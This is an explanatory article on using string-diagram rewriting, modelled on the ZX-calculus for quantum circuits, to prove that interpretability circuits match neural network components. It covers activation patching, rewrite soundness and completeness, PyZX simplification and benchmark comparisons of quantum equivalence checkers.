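# Diagram rewriting as a way to prove that an interpreted circuit matches part of a neural network

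## What is a circuit claim, and what would it mean to prove one with diagrams?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the steps a trained neural network takes to compute its outputs and which parts of the network carry them out. Many of the field's results are circuit claims. A circuit claim is a claim that a small, readable computation (the circuit) gives the same results as a chosen part of the network (the component) on a stated set of inputs, either exactly or within a stated error. Researchers usually support such claims by running the network on sample inputs.

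Quantum computing has a stricter method for a similar problem. Researchers draw two quantum circuits as diagrams in a notation called the ZX-calculus, then try to turn one diagram into the other through small steps, each proven to preserve the diagram's meaning. If they succeed, they have proved the two quantum circuits equal. How far this method can work for neural networks is an open question. The answer depends first on what a circuit claim asserts, because "the same results" can mean at least five different things.

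### Networks, components and circuits

A neural network is a calculation that runs in layers and uses adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A simple layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed function ρ to every number in the result. The layer therefore computes ρ(Wx + b), and each entry of the output comes from one neuron. In many networks the fixed function is ReLU, ρ(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Language models also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from positions in that text, with weights that depend on the text itself.

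A neural network learns its algorithm in training rather than getting it from a programmer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as learned parameters that implement an algorithm, and splits the job of recovering that algorithm into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The recovered algorithm can be odd. For example, a small transformer (the standard design for language models) that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) did it with a Fourier transform, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

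Formally, a circuit is usually a subgraph. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) represents the network as a graph G whose nodes are neurons, attention heads or other units the researcher picks, and a circuit C is a selection from that graph. C alone does not define a function, because nodes outside it feed into nodes inside it and need values. Fixing those outside nodes at constants α gives a function f_C(x | rest = α) to compare with the full network's f_G(x). Researchers also use "circuit" more loosely, for a formula or short program that is not a piece of the network but supposedly does the same job.

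### How researchers test a circuit claim

The standard test is activation patching, which overwrites some of the network's internal values during a run with values saved from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces the value at one place, such as the output of one layer, with the saved one. The experimenter measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for every layer. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a layer that shifts the answer has something to do with the landmark and not with, say, English grammar.

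The direction of copying determines what the experiment shows. Copying values from a normal run into a corrupted one (denoising) shows which values are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a normal run (noising) shows which values are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a part C switches on only when A and B are both on. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks C. If instead either A or B is enough to switch C on, corrupting A alone changes nothing, and an experimenter who stops there will wrongly leave A out of the circuit. Real models contain such redundancy. When researchers knock out certain attention heads, backup heads take over part of the job, about 70% of it in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

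To test a whole circuit, researchers patch everything outside it. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of language models that take audio, uses a typical score. Write P for performance on the task. Then

S = (P(patched model) − P(counterfactual input)) / (P(clean input) − P(counterfactual input)),

where the patched model computes the circuit's values from the clean input and takes all other values from the counterfactual one. S = 1 means that the circuit recovers all of the clean performance, and S = 0 means that it recovers none. A good score by itself is thin support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, knocking the circuit out destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that played no part in the search.

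All of this is causal evidence, and a circuit that passes deserves some confidence, but this evidence is far from proof. One problem is that the score depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the most studied circuit in any language model, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original test compared the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and the circuit recovered 87% of the gap between them. The figure rose when Miller and colleagues patched connections between nodes instead of the nodes themselves, with a median well above 100% in the setting closest to the original hypothesis. It fell when they patched in values from single prompts instead of averages,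 and rose when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of averaging first. No two of the seven earlier studies they tabulated had used the same procedure.

They also showed that the circuit itself can depend on the procedure, using a tiny transformer whose workings they knew fully because a compiler had produced it from a program. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by setting it to zero, which destroys the information, but not if it is tested by swapping in its value from another input, which changes nothing.

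The GPT-2 circuit's score also varied widely from prompt to prompt, even with the procedure held fixed. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matches the model on average but misses it on many individual prompts, because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. This seems the more serious of the two findings, since no choice of procedure fixes it.

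Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching only tests behaviour on the chosen prompts. Hadad and colleagues measured how often agreement extends beyond the samples in image classifiers. They searched for circuits that stayed within a set tolerance of the network on sampled images, then checked whether the agreement held for every small change to those images. It held for 46.5% of the circuits on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 27.6% on GTSRB (traffic signs), 19.2% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 9.5% on TaxiNet (runway views from a taxiing aircraft). Images vary continuously, so no finite set of samples covers them. There are finitely many text prompts of a given length, but far too many to test. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens.

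### Five meanings of "equivalent"

Let f be the function that the component computes and g the function that the circuit computes.

| Meaning | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Equal on all inputs | f(x) = g(x) for every x |
| Equal on a region | f(x) = g(x) for every x in a bounded set Z, for instance all x with entries between −1 and 1 |
| Within ε on a region | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in Z |
| Close on average | the mean distance between f(x) and g(x) over some data is small |
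| Equal under interventions | f and g still agree after one overwrites corresponding internal values in both |

Patching scores mostly measure average closeness in a model where the experimenter has overwritten the values outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues seek stronger guarantees. Their "input-robust" circuits stay within a tolerance on a whole region, with the outside values fixed at α. Their "patching-robust" circuits meet a form of the intervention condition. The input is held at a reference point, and the output must stay within the tolerance for all values the outside components could take on inputs in a region. Circuits found by the usual methods, which set outside values to zero or to their mean, passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset.

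If two diagrams stand for ordinary functions, an equation between them means that the functions agree on every input. They therefore agree on every region of inputs, and both the worst-case error and the average error on any dataset are zero. Most circuit claims in the literature are false if read as exact equations, because the circuits only approximate the network, for example by recovering 87% of its performance.

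Equality on all inputs does not give equality under interventions. A toy network from the same paper by Hadad and colleagues makes this plain. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Here ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six nodes with ⊕, and nearly everything cancels, so the network computes x₂. The node v₁ alone also computes x₂, as do v₂ and v₄ together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The network and both circuits therefore agree on all four inputs. But manually flipping the value of v₂ flips the output of the network and of the circuit made of v₂ and v₄. The circuit made of v₁ doesn't contain v₂, so its output stays the same. Whether a good explanation must also match the network under such flips is a separate dispute about intervention-based accounts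 of explanation.

### String diagrams

A string diagram is a drawing of boxes joined by wires that has a precise mathematical meaning. Each box is a process, with inputs on the left and outputs on the right, and each wire carries data. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) builds all diagrams from basic boxes, plain wires and wire crossings, using two operations. Sequential composition, written c ; d, connects the outputs of diagram c to the inputs of diagram d. Parallel composition, written c ⊗ d, places c above d with no connection between them.

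Different formulas often give the same diagram. Suppose four boxes form a square, with c₁ and c₂ on the left and d₁ and d₂ on the right. We can stack the boxes in each column and then join the columns, (c₁ ⊗ c₂) ; (d₁ ⊗ d₂), or join the boxes in each row and then stack the rows, (c₁ ; d₁) ⊗ (c₂ ; d₂). Both formulas give the same drawing, so nobody has to prove them equal. A diagram's meaning depends only on which ports are connected, so we can stretch wires, cross or uncross them, and slide boxes along them, as long as the same ports stay connected and no wire bends backwards. The ports on each box are ordered, because swapping the inputs of an operation like subtraction can change the result.

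Neural networks use each number many times, so their diagrams also need a copy box, which splits a wire into two, and a discard box, which ends a wire. The formula f(g(x), g(x), y) doesn't show whether to compute g(x) twice or compute it once and reuse the result. Diagrams show the difference. If g(x) is computed twice, x goes through a copy box and then into two g boxes. If it is computed once, x goes through a single g box and then the result goes through a copy box. A law that lets a box slide through a copy box makes the two diagrams equal. This law holds if g is a function but fails if g is random, because tossing one coin and copying the result is not the same as tossing two coins.

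That example depends on the difference between syntax and semantics. The syntax is the drawing, and the semantics is a rule, usually written ⟦·⟧, that assigns each diagram what it stands for. We only have to choose meanings for the wires and the basic boxes, and the rest follows. Composing in sequence means applying one function after the other, and composing in parallel means applying both side by side to a pair of inputs. The copy box becomes x ↦ (x, x), and the discard box throws its input away. The meaning of a large diagram therefore depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they connect.

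For ReLU networks a natural choice is to let each wire carry a real number and to take these basic boxes:

- copy and discard
- addition, with two inputs and one output
- multiplication by a fixed number w
- constants, with no input
- ρ

The diagram of a layer copies each input once for every neuron, multiplies each copy by its weight, adds the results and the neuron's constant, and applies ρ. A trained network is then a very large string diagram built from six kinds of box. A circuit in the subgraph sense is also a diagram, with constant boxes supplying the values α in place of the rest of the network. The semantics uses exact real numbers, but hardware rounds them, so a proof in this system is about the idealised network.

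### Rewriting

A rewrite rule is an equation l = r between two small diagrams with the same inputs and outputs. It lets us replace l with r inside a larger diagram. A proof by rewriting is a chain of such replacements that turns one diagram into another. For a circuit claim, the chain would start with a diagram of the trained component and end with a diagram of the circuit.

A rule is sound if it never changes the meaning, that is, if ⟦l⟧ = ⟦r⟧. A sound rule can be used anywhere in a larger diagram, and the whole method depends on this. If l sits inside a big diagram, we can gather everything before it into a diagram c₁ and everything after it into c₂, with the wires that bypass l running alongside it. Leaving those wires out of the notation, the big diagram is c₁ ; l ; c₂. Its meaning depends on l only through ⟦l⟧, and ⟦r⟧ is the same function, so c₁ ; r ; c₂ has the same meaning. This argument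 works for c₁ and c₂ of any size. Someone can therefore check a rule on two neurons once, with pencil and paper, and then use it in a network with billions of weights without running that network.

Completeness is the converse of soundness: a set of rules is complete if it can turn any diagram into any other diagram with the same meaning. If the rules are sound but incomplete, some true equations have no proof, so failing to find a proof is little evidence that an equation is false. Completeness is usually much harder to prove than soundness, because it concerns all diagrams, while soundness only requires checking each rule. Piedeleu and Zanasi give a small example of a complete set of rules. Their diagrams use one box that merges two wires into one and another that starts a new wire from nothing. These two boxes are enough to draw every function between finite sets. A wire runs from each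 element to its image, wires that arrive at the same place merge, and a new wire starts for any element that nothing reaches. The same function has many drawings, which differ in the order of the merges. Three familiar laws (the order of merging does not matter, the grouping does not matter, and merging with a newly started wire does nothing) are enough to turn any drawing of a function into any other drawing of the same function.

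Proofs of completeness often go through a normal form, a standard shape to which one can reduce every diagram. Bonchi, Gadducci and colleagues (2020), in *String Diagram Rewrite Theory I*, illustrate the idea with ordinary formulas. Take a multiplication that satisfies (x · y) · z = x · (y · z), with a unit ε that does nothing. Use the equations in one direction only: move brackets to the right and delete units. Then

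((a · b) · (c · ε)) · d ⇒ ((a · b) · c) · d ⇒ (a · b) · (c · d) ⇒ a · (b · (c · d)),

and there it stops. Every formula ends at a unique right-bracketed form without units, whichever step one takes first. To decide whether two formulas are equal, reduce both and look. Where a rewrite system for networks has such forms, checking a circuit claim becomes routine in principle: reduce the component, reduce the circuit, compare. Without them somebody, or some program, has to search for the chain of steps.

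To let a program rewrite diagrams, Bonchi and colleagues store each diagram as a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge may join any number of nodes. Boxes become edges and wires become nodes. A program could store diagrams as formulas, but most of its work would then be rearranging brackets to expose the left side of a rule. To apply a rule to a hypergraph, the program finds a copy of the rule's left side, l, deletes it except for the nodes where it meets its surroundings, and glues the right side, r, onto those nodes. This is called double-pushout rewriting because each step is described by two gluings, which category theory calls pushouts. Gluing l to the surroundings gives the old diagram, and gluing r to them gives the new one.

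Bonchi and colleagues proved this procedure sound and complete for diagrams whose wires may branch and merge freely, a setting they extend to cover the ZX-calculus. Diagrams of functions have to be less permissive. Piedeleu and Zanasi show that if every box may slide through a copy box and wires may also bend backwards, any two diagrams with the same inputs and outputs become equal, even if they represent different functions.

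For diagrams that run strictly from input to output, *String Diagram Rewrite Theory II* (2021) requires matches to be convex, which means that no path may leave the matched part and later re-enter it. If one did, the big diagram could not be cut into a part before l and a part after it, and the argument for using the rule in context would fail. *Rewriting for Symmetric Monoidal Categories with Commutative (Co)Monoid Structure* (2022) develops a version that can build the laws of copying and discarding into the matching, which is closer to what is needed for neural networks.

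### Two neurons that equal a wire

For example, a component might have one input x and two ReLU neurons. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the component outputs the difference between their outputs, ρ(x) − ρ(−x). The circuit claim is that this component equals a bare wire carrying x.

At x = 3, ρ(3) = 3 and ρ(−3) = 0, so the difference is 3. At x = −2, ρ(−2) = 0 and ρ(2) = 2, so the difference is −2. These checks test the equation on only two samples. Proving that it holds for every real number takes two cases. If x ≥ 0, then ρ(x) = x and ρ(−x) = 0, so the output is x. If x < 0, then ρ(x) = 0 and ρ(−x) = −x, so the output is 0 − (−x) = x.

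As a rewrite rule it looks like this. On the left side, a wire comes in and meets a copy box. The upper branch passes through ρ. The lower branch passes through multiplication by −1, then ρ, then multiplication by −1 again. An addition box joins the branches, and one wire goes out. The right side is a single wire with nothing on it. In symbols,

copy ; (ρ ⊗ (×(−1) ; ρ ; ×(−1))) ; add = wire.

Now put the two neurons in a slightly larger network with inputs a and b:

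- h₁ = ρ(a − 2b)
- h₂ = ρ(−a + 2b)
- h₃ = ρ(b)
- y = ρ(h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃ − 1)

The claim is that h₁ and h₂ together just pass a − 2b along. The rule does not apply at once, because h₂ has its own separate weights, −1 and 2, and the left side of the rule is nowhere in sight. A few other sound steps bring it out. First, arithmetic on the weights: −a + 2b is −1 times (a − 2b), so one can redraw h₂ as receiving a − 2b through a ×(−1) box. The diagram now computes a − 2b twice, once for each neuron. The law for sliding boxes through copies, read backwards, merges the two into one computation followed by a copy box. In the last line, the weight −1 on h₂ supplies the second ×(−1) box, and since addition does not care about grouping, one can add h₁ and −h₂ before anything else. This is exactly the left side of the rule. Replace it by a wire, and what remains is

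y = ρ(a − 2b + 3ρ(b) − 1),

with two neurons fewer. At a = 1, b = 2 the original has h₁ = 0, h₂ = 3 and h₃ = 2, so y = ρ(0 − 3 + 6 − 1) = 2, and the shorter formula gives ρ(−3 + 6 − 1) = 2 as well. The check is a courtesy, since every step was sound.

Even in an example this small, the match can fail. If another neuron also takes h₁ as an input, a wire leaves from the middle of the pattern, and deleting the pattern would leave that wire unconnected. Sliding the ρ of h₁ through the copy box after it fixes this by making a second h₁ for the other neuron. The rule then applies to the original pair, but the network loses one neuron instead of two.

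The other complication, which has no such remedy, is that training does not produce weights of exactly −1 and 2. If h₂ is ρ(−a + 1.99b), then at a = 0, b = 1 the pair outputs −1.99 where the wire would carry −2. Most researchers would still call the wire a good description of the pair, but the equation between them is false, so no sound rule can prove it.

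## How does the ZX-calculus prove that two quantum circuits are equal?

The two-neuron example depended on a single special rule, but quantum computing has a full set of such rules. They belong to the ZX-calculus, a string-diagram language for quantum computations that Bob Coecke and Ross Duncan introduced in 2008. Programs use these rules to shrink quantum circuits and to check whether two circuits are equal, including some circuits with hundreds of thousands of gates. The ZX-calculus is the best evidence so far of what diagram rewriting can do in practice.

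### Qubits and gates

The state of a qubit is a pair of complex numbers, α₀ and α₁, with |α₀|² + |α₁|² = 1. Physicists write it as α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩, where |0⟩ stands for the pair (1, 0) and |1⟩ for (0, 1). Several qubits together need one number for every string of bits, so n qubits need 2ⁿ numbers. A gate multiplies this list by a matrix, and a quantum circuit is a sequence of gates on horizontal wires, one wire per qubit. Three kinds of gate are enough here:

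- The phase gate Z_α leaves |0⟩ alone and multiplies |1⟩ by e^{iα}. Its matrix is [1 0; 0 e^{iα}], with a semicolon between the rows. The gate with α = π/2 has the name S, and the one with α = π/4 has the name T.
- The Hadamard gate H has the matrix (1/√2)[1 1; 1 −1]. It turns |0⟩ into |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Two Hadamard gates in a row cancel.
- CNOT acts on two qubits and flips the second (the target) when the first (the control) is 1. On bits it computes |x, y⟩ ↦ |x, x ⊕ y⟩.

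Two quantum circuits count as equal if their matrices agree up to a global phase, a factor e^{iθ} that no measurement can detect. Computing both matrices to compare them is impractical for large circuits, since each matrix has about 10^15 rows for 50 qubits.

### Spiders and their rules

A ZX-diagram has two kinds of node, Z spiders and X spiders. Each has any number of wires and carries an angle, its phase. Peham, Burgholzer and Wille (2022), in *Equivalence Checking of Quantum Circuits with the ZX-Calculus*, give the meaning of a Z spider with phase α as

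|0…0⟩⟨0…0| + e^{iα} |1…1⟩⟨1…1|,

where the ⟨…| parts refer to the inputs and the |…⟩ parts to the outputs. In other words, the matrix has a 1 where every wire carries 0, e^{iα} where every wire carries 1, and zeros everywhere else. The formula for an X spider is the same with |+⟩ and |−⟩ in place of |0⟩ and |1⟩. On bits, this makes an X spider with phase 0 a parity check: its matrix is nonzero only where an even number of wires carry 1. So a Z spider forces its wires to agree, and an X spider forces their sum to be even.

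Many familiar operations are small spiders. A Z spider with one input, one output and phase α is the gate Z_α, and an X spider with one input, one output and phase π is a NOT gate. A Z spider with one input, two outputs and phase 0 copies a bit. An X spider with two inputs, one output and phase 0 computes |x, y⟩ ↦ |x ⊕ y⟩/√2. A CNOT combines the last two. A Z spider on the control wire copies x, and a wire carries the copy to an X spider on the target wire, which adds it to y. The diagram stands for CNOT divided by √2, and most papers ignore such constants.

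The main rules, as van de Wetering (2020), in *ZX-calculus for the working quantum computer scientist*, and Peham and colleagues present them, are these:

- Fusion: two spiders of the same colour that share a wire merge into one, and their phases add.
- Identity: a spider with phase 0 and exactly two wires is a plain wire.
- Colour change: putting H on every wire of a Z spider gives an X spider with the same phase, and vice versa.
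- Copying: an X spider with a single wire and phase 0 or π, which stands for |0⟩ or |1⟩ up to a constant, passes through a phase-0 Z spider and comes out on each of its other wires.
- Bialgebra: adding two bits and then copying the result is the same as copying both bits and then adding the copies in pairs.
- Hopf law: if two wires join the same Z spider and the same X spider, both wires can go.

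The Hopf law is easier to understand in terms of bits. The Z spider forces the two wires to carry the same bit b. Since b + b is always even, the two wires never affect the parity check at the X spider, so cutting them changes the result only by a constant factor of 1/2.

Each of these rules also holds with the colours exchanged. Wires have no direction and may bend backwards. Section 1 ruled out backward bends for diagrams of functions because they would make everything equal. This does not happen in quantum diagrams because the Z spider copies only |0⟩ and |1⟩. Given |+⟩, it produces (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which is not two copies of |+⟩, so boxes in general do not slide through it.

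### Two CNOT gates cancel

Take two CNOT gates in a row with the same control and the same target. The claim is that together they do nothing.

1. Draw the diagram. The control wire has two Z spiders, the target wire has two X spiders, and a vertical wire joins each Z spider to the X spider below it.
2. Fuse the two Z spiders, which are neighbours on the control wire, and do the same with the two X spiders. One Z spider and one X spider remain, with two wires between them.
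3. Apply the Hopf law and delete both of those wires.
4. Each spider now has phase 0, one wire in and one wire out, so by the identity rule it is a plain wire.

Only two bare wires remain, and they represent doing nothing. The constants agree too. Each CNOT diagram stands for CNOT/√2, so the first diagram stands for half the product of the two CNOTs, and the Hopf law contributes a factor of 1/2 on the other side. *Rethinking Quantum Circuits* (2026) says that any trustworthy diagram proof should state what each node means and which angles are allowed, name each rule as it is used, and track the inputs, outputs and constants.

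The same four steps work when the two gates are part of a 50-qubit quantum circuit, whose matrix is too large to write down. For two qubits alone, multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices would be just as easy.

Phases like π/4 make larger diagrams hard to simplify when they cannot merge with a neighbouring spider. A T gate, which is a Z spider with phase π/4, causes no difficulty if it is added to the example's control wire between the two CNOTs. It fuses with its neighbours, the Hopf law removes the double wire as before, and a single T gate is left. If the T gate is on the target wire instead, the two Z spiders on the control wire still fuse, but the T gate's Z spider keeps the two X spiders apart, so the Hopf law does not apply. The quantum circuit now multiplies |x, y⟩ by e^{iπ/4} when x ⊕ y = 1, which bare wires cannot do.

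### Which equations the rules can prove

For the first nine years of the calculus, the main open question was whether its rules were complete. Researchers answered it in stages, each covering a larger range of angles.

Miriam Backens proved in 2013 that the rules are complete for the Clifford fragment, where every phase is a multiple of π/2. This fragment covers all quantum circuits made of H, S and CNOT gates. These circuits matter for error correction, but an ordinary computer can simulate them efficiently, so the result leaves out the computations that people want quantum computers for. The rules known at the time could not prove every true equation between diagrams outside that fragment.

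In 2017 Emmanuel Jeandel, Simon Perdrix and Renaud Vilmart found a complete set of rules for the Clifford+T fragment, where phases are multiples of π/4. Quantum circuits in this fragment can approximate any quantum computation to any accuracy. Amar Hadzihasanovic, Kang Feng Ng and Quanlong Wang then found a complete set for diagrams with any angles, which can represent every linear map between qubits. Any true equation between such maps can therefore be proved by rewriting diagrams.

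A complete set of rules is of limited use to a program. Peham and colleagues note that completeness for all angles takes an extra rule with nested trigonometric functions, which is awkward to apply automatically. Huang, Chareton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equivalence Checking of Quantum Circuits via Path-Sum and Weighted Model Counting* that insisting on completeness pushes a rewriting method back to plain matrix calculations, so practical tools give up completeness for speed.

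### Automatic simplification in PyZX

Early software such as Quantomatic suggested rewrites to a user. *Completeness and the ZX-calculus* (2016) points out that such a program can derive only true equalities, because every rule it applies is sound. *PyZX* (Kissinger and van de Wetering, 2019) introduced the current standard tool, an open-source Python library of the same name for large diagrams. It needs no user to choose the rewrites, because it applies rules only in the direction that makes the diagram smaller.

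PyZX first converts a diagram to graph-like form. It uses the colour-change rule to turn every X spider into a Z spider, fuses spiders where it can, and removes loops and double wires. The result is a simple graph whose nodes are Z spiders and whose edges each carry one Hadamard gate. Every input and output has its own spider.

Most of the simplification then uses two operations from graph theory, which *Graph-theoretic Simplification of Quantum Circuits with the ZX-calculus* (2019) describes. One of them, local complementation, removes an interior spider with phase π/2 or −π/2. For every pair of that spider's neighbours, it deletes the edge between them if there is one and adds an edge if there isn't. If the removed phase was π/2, each neighbour's phase drops by π/2. Suppose a spider with phase π/2 has neighbours a, b and c with phases 0, π/4 and π, and that only a and b share an edge. After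 the spider is removed, a and b have no edge between them, c has an edge to both, and the phases of a, b and c are −π/2, −π/4 and π/2.

Pivoting removes two adjacent interior spiders whose phases are 0 or π. It sorts their other neighbours into three groups (those attached to one spider, to the other, or to both). For each pair of neighbours from different groups, it removes the edge between them if there is one and adds an edge if there isn't. It also changes some phases by π. Both operations follow from the ZX rules. Yeung, Meichanetzidis and colleagues point out in *Teaching small transformers to rewrite ZX diagrams* that each operation reduces the number of spiders, so the procedure terminates in polynomial time.

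In a Clifford diagram, every interior spider has a phase that lets one of these operations remove it. A phase of π/4 does not allow this, so *Reducing T-count with the ZX-calculus* (Kissinger and van de Wetering, 2019) introduced phase gadgets. A gadget moves the phase onto a small side branch so that the original spider can be removed. It typically represents a phase that depends on the parity of several wires, like the e^{iπ/4} for x ⊕ y = 1 in the example with the T gate on the target. If two gadgets are attached to the same set of spiders, they merge and their phases add, so two T gates from distant parts of a quantum circuit can become one S gate. In the final diagram, every remaining interior spider has a phase like π/4 or belongs to a gadget. *Causal flow preserving optimisation of quantum circuits in the ZX-calculus* (2023) calls this reduced gadget form.

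T gates are worth removing because each one typically takes at least ten times the resources of a Clifford gate on an error-corrected quantum computer. The simplified diagram no longer looks like a quantum circuit, and turning it back into one is hard in general. Kissinger and van de Wetering avoid this step with a method they call phase teleportation. They only record which phases merged, then return to the original circuit and give one gate the sum of the two angles and the other an angle of 0. *Reinforcement Learning Based Quantum Circuit Optimization via ZX-Calculus* (2023) recommends using phase teleportation before other methods, since it leaves the two-qubit gates where they were.

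On 36 benchmark quantum circuits, the method matched the best previous T-count in 20 cases and beat it in 6. It reduced a 24-qubit adder from 399 T gates to 173, where the previous best was 213, and a 191-qubit adder from 2,618 to 504, the same as the previous best. Running a further optimiser on the output beat earlier results on 20 of the 36 circuits. Most runs took a few seconds on a laptop. *AlchemQ* (Laabs, 2026) measured an average reduction of 21.4% with PyZX on a different set of 82 quantum circuits with T gates.

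### Checking equality

The same simplifier can check whether two quantum circuits G and G′ are equal. One reason to do this is that compilers can have bugs. Laabs recounts that two verification projects found six bugs in Qiskit, IBM's widely used quantum software.

Every quantum circuit has an inverse, obtained by reversing the order of the gates and inverting each one. To compare circuits G and G′, the checker draws G followed by the inverse of G′ and simplifies the diagram. If G and G′ are equal, the diagram represents the identity. If the simplifier reduces it to bare wires that don't cross, this proves that the circuits are equal, and the list of rewrites is a certificate. If the wires cross, the circuits are equal up to a reordering of the qubits, which compilers often introduce on purpose. The CNOT proof above is a small example of this method, because CNOT is its own inverse.

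If the simplifier stops anywhere else, the two quantum circuits may differ, or they may be equal and the simplifier too weak to prove it. Even with a complete set of rules, the simplifier can miss a proof, because some proofs have to make a diagram larger before they can make it smaller, and the simplifier never makes a diagram larger. Even the short proof by Peham and colleagues that three CNOTs make a swap uses the fusion rule in both directions.

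Peham and colleagues proved that if two Clifford circuits are equal, the simplifier always reaches bare wires. They also found an equal pair of non-Clifford circuits for which it stops before reaching bare wires, although the remaining diagram's matrix is the identity. Both circuits flip one qubit when three others are all 1. One uses 31 gates, and the other uses 33 gates and a spare qubit as working memory. These are small circuits of a common type, so the gap could matter in practice. *Equivalence checking of quantum circuits via intermediary matrix product operator* (2024) also describes the ZX check as efficient for large quantum circuits but incomplete.

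A stuck diagram can still be a useful warning that two circuits differ. Kissinger and van de Wetering checked all 36 of their optimised quantum circuits against the originals, and every pair reduced to bare wires. They then checked another team's published optimised circuits. All but one passed, and a different tool showed that the one that failed was wrong.

### How it compares with other checkers

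Peham and colleagues rewrote the ZX checker in C++ and compared it with a checker based on decision diagrams. A decision diagram stores a huge matrix compactly by keeping only one copy of any block that repeats. The decision-diagram tool also ran 16 simulations alongside to catch unequal pairs early. The team took well-known algorithms and reversible circuits (ordinary logic written with quantum gates), compiled them for a 65-qubit IBM machine or optimised them, and compared the result with the original. They also made faulty copies, one with a gate missing and one with a CNOT upside down. Each check had an hour. These are some of the times for pairs that really were equal:

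| Algorithm | Qubits | Gates in each | ZX | Decision diagrams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier transform, compiled | 38 | 3,591 and 10,449 | 0.32 s | over 1 h |
| Phase estimation, compiled | 39 | 3,823 and 11,552 | 3.19 s | over 1 h |
| Grover search, compiled | 8 | 12,482 and 22,860 | 12.15 s | 0.91 s |
| Grover search, optimised | 11 | 308,074 and 307,322 | 2,178 s | 0.07 s |
| Random walk, compiled | 8 | 14,084 and 19,755 | 1,289 s | 0.57 s |
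| Random walk, compiled | 9 | 29,325 and 41,942 | over 1 h | 1.31 s |

The ZX-calculus does better than decision diagrams on the Fourier transform and phase estimation, which contain many rotations by small angles. Rounding errors make matrix blocks that should be identical differ slightly, so the decision diagram can no longer share them and may grow exponentially. A ZX-diagram never grows during the check. Decision diagrams do better on Grover search and the random walk because these circuits contain large pieces of ordinary logic, whose matrices have many repeated blocks. The ZX rules mostly do not take advantage of this repetition.

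Both checkers gave the right answer whenever they finished. The ZX checker reduced every equal pair it finished to bare wires, despite the known counterexample. On faulty copies, it could only report that it had found no proof, whereas the simulations found a difference in under two seconds for every reversible circuit in the published tables.

PyZX did less well in a more recent comparison. Huang and colleagues took 37 quantum circuits from a standard suite, used Qiskit to translate each into a different set of gates, and gave four tools 200 seconds to prove that the two versions were equal. PyZX succeeded on 5 of the 37. QCEC, which runs ZX rewriting, decision diagrams and simulation in parallel, succeeded on 26. Quokka#, which turns the question into a counting problem over logical formulas, succeeded on 27, and Huang and colleagues' own tool, QuPRS, succeeded on 30.

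The three graph-state circuits among PyZX's failures need only Clifford gates, so the theorem guarantees a proof when their phases are exact. The failures most likely come from numerical error rather than from the rewrite rules. The translation expresses gates as rotations with numerical angles, and PyZX lacks the handling of rounding errors and reordered qubits that Peham and colleagues added to their version. When they changed two phases in a small diagram by 10^−15, the exact method got stuck far from bare wires. They therefore round phases close to a multiple of π/2 and continue simplifying. This works well in practice, but it can declare two different circuits equal, and the rounding threshold does not bound the total error.

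QuPRS suggests a better use for incomplete rewriting. It represents a quantum circuit as a sum over paths, simplifies the sum with sound rules, and passes whatever remains to a complete counting procedure. In a test on these benchmarks, the rules alone solved 14 cases, counting alone solved 28, and the combination solved 29, often much faster than counting alone. On one 20-qubit phase-estimation circuit, the combination took 0.6 seconds, while counting alone ran out of time.

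Methods without diagram rewriting have also handled large circuits. *Manjushri* (2026), which compares local fingerprints of two quantum circuits, handled nearly all random Clifford+T circuits of 32 to 128 qubits up to a depth of about 38 layers. Laabs used ZX and attached a certificate to every optimised circuit. The checker first tries full ZX simplification. If that fails and the circuit has at most six qubits, it compares matrices numerically. It returns "certified", "rejected" or "inconclusive". All 400 optimisation runs on 100 benchmark circuits were certified, but the pairs mostly came from the optimiser's own small rewrites, which are the easiest case for such a checker.

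### Diagrams as formulas in theorem provers

PyZX stores diagrams as graphs, while general theorem provers work on formulas. Some of these provers have the advantage of producing proofs that independent programs can check. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (Cailler, Delorme and Tourret, 2026) provides test problems to measure how well provers handle diagrams written as formulas. The problems use none of the ZX rules. Each gives two formulas for the same drawing, built from sequential and parallel composition, and the prover must show that they are equal.

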